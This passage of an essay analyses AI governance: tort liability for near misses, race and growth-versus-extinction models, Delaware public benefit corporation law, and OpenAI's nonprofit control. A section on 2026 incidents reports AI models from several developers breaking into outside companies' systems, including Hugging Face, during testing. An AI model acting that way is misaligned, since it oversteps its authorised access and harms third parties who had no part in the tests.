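If the early release also had a 10% chance of causing a limited accident of this kind, punitive damages of a little over $100 billion would add more than $10 billion to the company's expected costs, enough to stop the release. Making the company bear the whole risk would take damages of $4.9 trillion, which it could not pay. So the method can deter a particular gamble, but it can make a company bear the whole risk of a catastrophe only where near misses are common or the catastrophe is smaller.

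In a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that companies might learn to eliminate near misses without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He wants damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also tends to prevent the larger one. In a piece for LawAI, a legal research institute, he concedes that liability works poorly for disasters that would probably come without warning.

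### The incidents of 2026

Four developers have already caused some harm to outsiders. In July, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Anthropic found three such cases among more than 141,000 of its own test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*), and by September it counted four. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems (CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

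These are clear externalities, because the organisations had no part in the tests. The damage seems to have been modest. Kerns relays that Gemini reportedly took no information. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would not sue for the time being, though he wanted American law changed. Ordinary liability works poorly when losses are small and victims are reluctant to sue. If these cases do indicate a larger danger, they are obvious candidates for Weil's punitive damages.

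Assigning blame may be easier than the novelty of the cases suggests. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court can infer fault without examining the software when a self-driving car runs a red light. She thinks the laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while companies that host or deploy the models should bear a share. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack.

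Companies also fear for their reputations, but the incidents did not drive investors away. In November, investors still valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each, though both might have been worth more without the incidents.

The episode also gives the influence premise some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, so one developer's openness seems to have prompted another's. Google confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, four months after the event. Heavy damages for near misses could make companies more careful, but unless the law rewarded disclosure, they could also make companies slower to look for incidents and admit them.

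### Racing

A developer that wants to be careful may worry that its rivals won't be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

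A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

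se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If that comes to more than 1, they take every precaution. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. If the lead is Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, so a close rival makes it less careful. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
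| Capabilities unknown, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Capabilities known, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Capabilities known, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

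Profit is one source of enmity, the degree to which a team minds a rival winning. Shareholders in the company that comes second may get very little, even if the winner's AI serves humanity well. Someone who cared only about the public would hardly mind which careful team won. OpenAI's old promise to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it made sense for an organisation with low enmity, but it is harder to keep once investors have paid a high price for their shares.

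The model also complicates Anthropic's hope of a race to the top. A careful company that joins the race adds a competitor and may narrow the leader's margin, so joining helps only if the company's good example outweighs those effects.

Unlike the model, real competition has no obvious finishing line, and a company may win back customers it has lost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, studied when it would be in competing companies' interest to cooperate on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they accept that AI may be a perpetual race, and note that being first is sometimes worth little because followers can learn from the leader's research.

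Take two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. With invented figures, the profits of one of them in billions of dollars might be:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | −2 |
| Company is careless | 10 | 2 |

Each company earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn $2 billion each instead of the $8 billion each they would earn if both were careful. If customers, courts or regulators take $3 billion from any careless company, that company earns $7 billion when its rival is careful and loses $1 billion when its rival is careless too. A company then does better to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

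In general, if p is the chance that the rival is careful, caution pays when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a and b are the top row of the table and c and d the bottom row. Askell and colleagues derive five ways to encourage cooperation from this: raise trust (p), raise the rewards of shared caution (a), make it less costly to be the only careful company (b), reduce the gain from exploiting a careful rival (c), or make shared carelessness more costly (d). Companies that meet repeatedly can also reward and punish one another, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

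Drug companies also race each other, but they haven't abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already penalise them for failures. Their evidence on self-regulation supports this explanation. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose penalties.

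This is a good reply to the claim that a race to the bottom is inevitable. It gives less support to leaving matters to investors, since most of the remedies rely on outsiders to penalize careless companies. Askell and colleagues also doubt that courts and customers would react in time if one advance put a company years ahead. Weil adds in the LawAI piece that if a laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to hurry, courts cannot feasibly make the laboratory pay for what those rivals then do.

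### Growth against survival

Even a single body with no rivals or shareholders would have to decide how much danger faster growth is worth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a simple model of that choice, in which using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision depends on.

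Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of losing it therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth using the AI. As people get richer, however, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. If v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, society should stop when

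v = g/δ

With these numbers, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, the limit would be five times. America has already passed that limit, so society should never start.

How soon v reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction.

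In a second version, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. AI may also halve the yearly death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
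| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can add only so much wellbeing and people in rich countries already have much of it. This seriously weakens any defense of a dangerous technology that relies on growth.

Longer life is a much better reason to accept the risk. Someone who might die in an AI disaster might also die of cancer, so a cure reduces the same kind of loss. Giving more weight to future generations can strengthen the point. Jones imagines that the same number of people are born every year and that each year of life counts equally. Doubling everyone's lifespan would then justify a risk of extinction of up to 50%, because twice as many people would be alive at any time.

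That conclusion depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and would accept less risk. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. In his model, AI saves 0.5% of the population from death each year. A year's delay would only postpone the cures by a year, so, counting only those deaths, it is roughly worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. *'The AI Dilemma'*, another writer's extension of the model, looked at such pauses, and a correction in August 2025 found that some delay was best under certain assumptions.

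Jones's calculation weighs everyone's gains against everyone's risk of death, but the company that decides when to release a model does not. Its owners receive only part of the benefit and bear an even smaller part of the harm. Jones's calculation also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, because they gain less from further consumption. Wealthy investors would therefore have good personal reasons to want AI developed carefully, if each didn't expect the others to proceed anyway.

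### Who keeps the gains

Even if AI makes the world much richer without causing a disaster, the public may get a smaller share of the gains than it did from past innovations. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the value they created, but rivals may be unable to copy or overtake an AI company with a long lead. Under his formula, a developer that kept half the value of each advance in the first year, with that share then shrinking by only 5% a year, would keep 29% of the value overall.

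An AI company could stay ahead for a long time if its systems speed up the development of their successors, widening its lead. So far, chatbots have been close substitutes for one another. While that continues, competition should pass most of the gains on to customers.

Low prices are less helpful to people who have lost their income. In an economy that produces $100, workers might earn $60 and owners $40. If AI doubled production but total wages fell to $30, owners would receive $170. Even strong competition between AI developers might not prevent this, because the money could go to the owners of chips, land and power stations instead. Earlier technologies destroyed many jobs but left most people with work that employers needed. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, history would be a poor guide to how widely the gains would spread. However, wages could rise wherever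 people were still needed.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed one remedy, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a set share of world output. If world output were $120 trillion a year, for example, a clause might claim 20% of a company's annual profits above $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of that output. A company that made $3 trillion in profit would then owe $360 billion. No company has ever earned close to the threshold, so signing costs little today and could win the goodwill of staff and governments.

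The clause might even make racing safer, because companies would mind losing less if the winner had to share its prize. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two teams (how much each minds losing to the other) cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns could have had a similar effect to the clause.

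But a company can keep its reported profits low by reinvesting everything, and one powerful enough to earn several trillion dollars a year might be hard to hold to an old promise. The clause also does nothing for people who lose their jobs before profits reach the threshold.

Shares would give the public a claim much sooner. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly, including national wealth funds that own stakes in AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Companies can also give shares away themselves, as Anthropic has promised to do. The promised minimum of 5% would be worth $75 billion at the price of its public offering, or about $9 per person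 worldwide.

A public fund would need a far larger stake to replace anyone's wages, and that would give governments a financial interest in the companies they are supposed to regulate. In the early-release example, a government that owned a tenth of the company would receive $2 billion of the gain, while its citizens would bear their share of a $500 billion risk.

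## What does public benefit corporation status require, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. How much this status restrains them depends partly on what Delaware law already requires of an ordinary company's directors, which is less than many people think.

### What ordinary directors owe

Craigslist, the classified advertising website, charges for a few types of ad and carries the rest for free. In early 2008 its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned about 72% of the company, and eBay owned 28%. After eBay began competing with Craigslist, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a takeover defence that in this case stopped eBay from selling its shares as a single block. They said they wanted to protect the site's culture of public service, after their deaths, from an owner who might try to make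 more money from it.

The Delaware courts struck down the pill in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The judge, William Chandler, admired the men's wish to serve communities, but they had accepted millions of dollars from eBay as a shareholder in a for-profit company. He wrote that directors of such a company must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders.

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, later tried to use the same duty to protect the public. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders also own shares in many other companies, so they lose money when Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a decision by Meta adds $1 billion to its own value but takes $3 billion from the value of the others. The fund gains $10 million on its Meta shares and loses $30 million on the rest. In McRitchie's view, directors who served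 the fund would have to reject that decision.

The Delaware judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct, whatever else those shareholders own. He agreed that companies can profit by harming outsiders, but called corporate law "the wrong tool for the job" of stopping them, because companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. Incorporating elsewhere is a less effective way to avoid regulation and taxes. Laster also stressed that directors may not knowingly break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine.

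If McRitchie had won, much of the public would still have been unprotected. Directors would have had to consider harm to the public only when it reduced the value of shareholders' other investments. A teenager's distress, for example, would have counted only if it eventually affected share prices.

### Must directors maximise profit?

Neither ruling requires directors to pick the most profitable option every time. Laster distinguishes the directors' aim, which is the company's long-term value to its shareholders, from the test a court applies when somebody sues them. That test is usually the business judgment rule, under which courts leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest and acted in good faith, and the decision had some rational business purpose.

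Chandler said the rule allows directors, for example, to give to charity, pay staff more than they have to, or promote a particular culture, as long as they could rationally believe that shareholders will eventually benefit. He did not order craigslist to charge for its free notices. But he applied a stricter test to the poison pill because directors can use such defences to protect their own power. The pill failed partly because the two men openly rejected the aim of making shareholders richer.

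*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that boards have no duty to reduce the harm their companies do to outsiders but may choose to do so, a freedom that *McRitchie* did not remove.

Take the AI developer that could gain $20 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. Even if it were an ordinary company, its directors could almost certainly finish the tests legally. A disaster might bankrupt the company, and a reputation for care might win customers, so a court would easily find a rational business purpose for the delay. An executive who says the law forced him to release the model early is probably wrong. He may be under great pressure to release it, but mainly from competitors, pay in shares, and shareholders who can vote the directors out.

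### The statute, clause by clause

The rules for PBCs take up eight short sections of Delaware's corporate code, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The code's examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological benefits. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) examined the charters of the most economically important PBCs and found most of the stated purposes too vague and aspirational to have much legal force. Anthropic's stated purpose, for example, does not define responsible AI development.

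Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. This is a real duty, but the code does not set how much weight each interest gets, so a board that gave 90% of its attention to profit could argue that it had balanced all three.

The code also makes the duty easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the early-release example, directors who had read a report putting the expected harm at $500 billion might fail even this test. But they would probably pass if they had relied in good faith on a more optimistic report.

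Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $100 million in shares can therefore count as disinterested when deciding whether to delay a profitable product. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model of nonprofits, someone with such a large stake in profits should not be the one choosing product quality.

Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the PBC rules, a director's failure to balance the three interests counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty, provided the director has no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise.

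At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses its own objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the statement must include both, along with facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, though its charter or bylaws can require both.

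### Who can sue

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders suing on behalf of an ordinary company face no such minimum, according to a casebook published on H2O.

Shareholders need a far smaller stake to sue a listed AI developer than an unlisted one. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its shareholders would need 2% of the company to sue, worth $25 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its shareholders can now sue with $2 million in shares, little more than a millionth of the company, instead of the $30 billion they would otherwise have needed.

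A charity or a group of worried citizens could therefore buy enough Anthropic shares to sue. It would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would approve their decision. Most other shareholders have little reason to sue, because winning might force the company to give up profits that would have gone to them.

The public has no right to sue over the balance, because the code expressly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If a PBC promised to cure a disease and then dropped the project for a more lucrative one, the patients could not sue its directors for failing to balance. People whom a PBC injures can still sue it under ordinary liability law, as they could any other company.

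### Easier to enter, easier to leave

When the Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, it let shareholders who opposed a conversion to PBC status make the company buy their shares at a price a court considered fair. These are called appraisal rights. Companies also needed more than an ordinary majority vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code still had a section on these votes and appraisal rights.

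In 2020, legislators removed the special vote requirement and dissenting shareholders' right to be bought out. A board can now propose adopting or dropping public benefit status, and holders of a majority of the votes can approve it, as with most charter amendments. This made the form more practical for large companies, which might have struggled to win the vote or afford many buyouts. It also weakened the commitment because, as Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out, shareholders became freer to abandon it.

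The same amendments strengthened directors' protection from damages. They also extended the minimum shareholding requirement from suits brought on the company's behalf to all suits over the balancing duty.

A company can make its PBC status harder to give up by writing a higher voting threshold into its charter, but few have done so. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) covers all 19 PBCs that had listed their shares by the end of 2023, except those that listed by merging with a shell company. Only four required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

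### A very high bid

PBC status makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company. Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $100, and its advisers think they are worth at most $120. One bidder offers $150 in cash for every share, but the directors expect the bidder to disband the safety team. A more careful buyer offers $135.

If the developer is an ordinary company, its directors will have trouble justifying a decision to resist the takeover bid. Since *Unocal*, a Delaware case from 1985, directors who resist a bid have had to show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. They may consider employees, customers and the community, but only where this also benefits shareholders. They can turn down a high bid if they believe in good faith that the shares will be worth more in the long run, but here their own advisers have told them that the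 shares won't be.

They also cannot choose a more careful buyer over one that offers more money. *Revlon*, decided the following year, requires directors who have chosen to sell a company for cash to get the best price they can. Revlon's board had favoured a buyer who promised to support the value of notes the company had issued, although a rival bidder had announced that it would beat any offer. The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by protecting the noteholders at the shareholders' expense.

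Gadinis thought Twitter's directors would have faced this problem if they had distrusted Elon Musk. Ortutay writes that if Twitter had been a PBC, it could have been required to consider more than shareholder value in the sale.

The directors of a PBC could probably reject the $150 offer or accept the $135 one, provided they had weighed all three interests. They could also accept the $150, and nobody outside the company could challenge how they had balanced those interests. Refusing might not be final, because shareholders could elect new directors who were willing to sell. If the company had a billion shares, the $150 offer would give shareholders $50 billion more than the market price.

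| | Can directors refuse to sell? | Can they choose the $135 bid? | Who can replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Only if they reasonably believe shareholders will do better by waiting | No | Shareholders |
| PBC | Yes, after balancing the three interests | Probably | Shareholders |
| PBC with directors elected by a trust or nonprofit | Yes, after balancing the three interests | Probably | The trust or nonprofit |
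| Nonprofit | Yes, and it has no shares to buy | It can sell its business, but must keep the money for its purpose | Often the board itself |

PBC status gives directors a legal defence for refusing a takeover bid, and governance restrictions can protect their jobs if they refuse. Founders with enough votes to block a sale could also protect them. Nine of the 19 companies in Dammann's study had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep founders in control.

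### Do investors avoid PBCs?

PBC status does not seem to have driven capital away, although that risk is one argument against restricting investors' power. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026), Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Among start-ups, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of companies generally. The gap remained when they compared companies of the same age, industry and home state, and when they left out investors who specialise in social causes.

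Founders who choose the form may also differ from other founders in ways that attract investors, so the comparison cannot show that PBC status itself attracts investment. The timing of conversions is better evidence of how investors view the form. Among companies that converted to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted at or after their first investment, often at the same time as that investment. Venture capitalists can usually veto such a change, so they evidently did not mind it much. The PBCs they backed also did at least as well as similar companies when the investors sold their stakes.

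The extra money seems to come largely from investors who care about more than profit. Venture capital firms put more into PBCs when they raised funds with a social aim, and less into local PBCs after states restricted public pension funds to considering only financial returns. *The Future or Fancy?*, an earlier study of venture investment by Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, also found that investors were coming to accept the form, but suggested that PBC status might be secondary in their decisions.

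These results are reassuring about a mild restriction but provide little evidence about a strong one, because investors in a PBC normally still elect the directors and can keep any profit the company makes. The sums invested in PBCs were also small until recently. The law firm Morrison & Foerster cites a study that found 295 venture-backed PBCs raised $2.5 billion between 2013 and 2019, less than a quarter of what OpenAI reportedly raised in a single round in November 2026.

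### Do PBCs behave differently?

There is much less evidence on how PBCs treat the public. Dammann matched each listed PBC with 20 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for as long, and found no significant difference in their scores for environmental, social and governance performance. With only 19 PBCs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and such scores are a rough measure of conduct. B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance, had certified 16 of the 19 PBCs or one of their subsidiaries, but Delaware does not require this outside check.

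The public learns little from the statements to shareholders, because many companies can keep them private. There are also few court rulings on the balancing duty. That could equally mean that directors balance the three interests well or that almost nobody has both the right to sue and a reason to.

Listed PBCs include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Veeva listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after Delaware made conversion easier. Their experience shows that a PBC can operate for years as a listed company under normal stock market pressures, though all three are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

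Their public benefits also tend to be good for business. Lemonade gives part of its revenue to social causes, and Vital Farms, another listed PBC, sells eggs from pasture-raised hens to people who want eggs produced that way. A company whose customers pay for the public benefit rarely has to choose between profit and mission. We can therefore learn little from these companies about what directors would do if keeping to the mission cost shareholders $20 billion.

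### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. xAI's stated purpose was to do significant overall good for society and the environment. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company was required to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and publish a report.

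xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. CNBC revealed the change in August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites CNBC's report and the company's filings with the state.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed over the following year that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. In May 2025, when Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC, he wrote that the form had become standard for "other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai", in a passage that Chen and Mezzanotti quote. A listed company could not drop the status so quietly, because it would have to ask its shareholders publicly to approve the change. But if they agreed, the people the company had promised to benefit could not stop it.

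### Freedom or less accountability?

Defenders of public benefit corporation (PBC) status value the freedom it gives directors to refuse profitable but harmful business. A PBC's directors can say openly that they are giving up money for the public's sake, while an ordinary board has to explain how the decision will eventually benefit shareholders.

*A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that the duties themselves are useful. Reporting gives directors who take it seriously a regular occasion to review their decisions and consider how to improve, and the commitment may also help create a culture that values the company's purpose. These benefits are plausible if the board already cares about the mission, but they offer no protection against a board that doesn't.

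The best-known critics of this general approach are the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they argue that directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first whatever they promise, because shareholders elect them and their pay depends on the share price. Asking directors to weigh everybody's interests would therefore do little for the public, but it would give managers an excuse for poor results and make it harder for shareholders to hold them to account. They also fear that such promises reduce the pressure for laws that would actually protect people.

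In later work with Kobi Kastiel, they studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in American states that let directors consider the interests of employees, customers and communities. The directors usually got good prices for shareholders and often secured benefits for executives, but they seldom negotiated much protection for anyone else. This is strong evidence that permission alone changes little. PBC directors might do better, since they have a duty to balance these interests with those of shareholders, and many chose to work for a company with a mission. But the duty is so hard to enforce that any improvement would have to come mostly from the directors' own convictions.

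Some evidence also suggests that loosening directors' duties to shareholders has drawbacks. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, who found that when Nevada loosened these duties, the affected listed companies had weaker governance and invested less. Those companies had not asked for the change, whereas a PBC's founders and investors choose the form.

How much accountability is lost depends on who holds the votes. If ordinary investors elect the directors, they can remove managers who use the mission as an excuse or who take it too seriously. If the founders hold most of the votes, they can put the public first at other shareholders' expense, but they can also choose not to, and neither the public nor the outside shareholders can vote them out.

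## How far has nonprofit control constrained OpenAI?

OpenAI's investors have never elected its directors. A nonprofit has formally had final authority over the company since 2015, so OpenAI is a good test of whether such control restrains a commercial AI developer. The table shows who held power over OpenAI at each stage and who stood to profit.

| Stage | Who had the final say | Who received the profits |
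|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Nobody |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the nonprofit |
| Plan of December 2024, never carried out | The company's own board | All shareholders, including the nonprofit, with no cap |
| Public benefit corporation, October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, which appoints the company's directors | All shareholders, with no cap; the nonprofit started with about 26% |

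### The nonprofit and the cap

Under the structure OpenAI had in 2015, its directors chose their own successors. Donors such as Elon Musk, who gave about $38 million, got no vote and no claim on future earnings. If the directors neglected the mission, it was mainly up to a state attorney general to act. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

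The for-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 had investors, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and only profits above that cap went to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, who were taking less risk.

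The cap was too high to limit investors' returns from ordinary or even spectacular success, but it would have made investors more cautious once their returns approached it. Suppose an investor's stake is already worth $1 billion, the most the cap allows, and the company is considering a gamble that is equally likely to double its value or destroy it. Without the cap, she would break even on average. With it, she would gain nothing if the company doubled in value and lose $1 billion if it failed, for an average loss of $500 million.

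As another safeguard, OpenAI announced in 2019 that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This came close to the condition that makes a nonprofit trustworthy in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, because the directors voting on those decisions could not share in the profits.

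### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to the company, learned of it only shortly before the public did.

Altman returned within five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion, and those shares might have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

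The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's removal for the new board, concluded that the old directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had sown distrust among senior leaders. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Besides facing opposition from investors, the directors gave staff very little explanation, which made it harder to win their support.

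The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees stay and work for his replacement. The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft could offer them computing power and already held rights to OpenAI's technology. A board in that position can insist on its decision only if it is prepared to lose most of the company.

### Giving up control, then keeping it

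OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control and left it with shares to fund its charitable work.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a group that included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware objecting to the nonprofit giving up control of OpenAI. The signatories argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, not to raise money for good causes. A nonprofit that controls a leading developer can pursue that purpose directly, for example by holding back a dangerous model, and they thought no payment could make up for losing that ability. They also objected to losing the profit cap and the directors' legal duty to put the mission first, which the attorneys general could enforce.

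A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California the same month. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control when it sent that reply. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who are elected officials with authority over charities. This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI's nonprofit status constraining the company, but the constraint came from outside OpenAI, whose leaders had been ready to end the nonprofit's control.

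OpenAI argued that the revised plan would help its mission in two ways, by keeping the nonprofit in control and by making it much richer. Its leaders said the OpenAI Foundation would become "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### The attorneys general's conditions

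The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated alongside her. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions that appear most fully in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, called Class N, which is separate from the nonprofit's ordinary stake.
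- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell the business or, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create more shares that can vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
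- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

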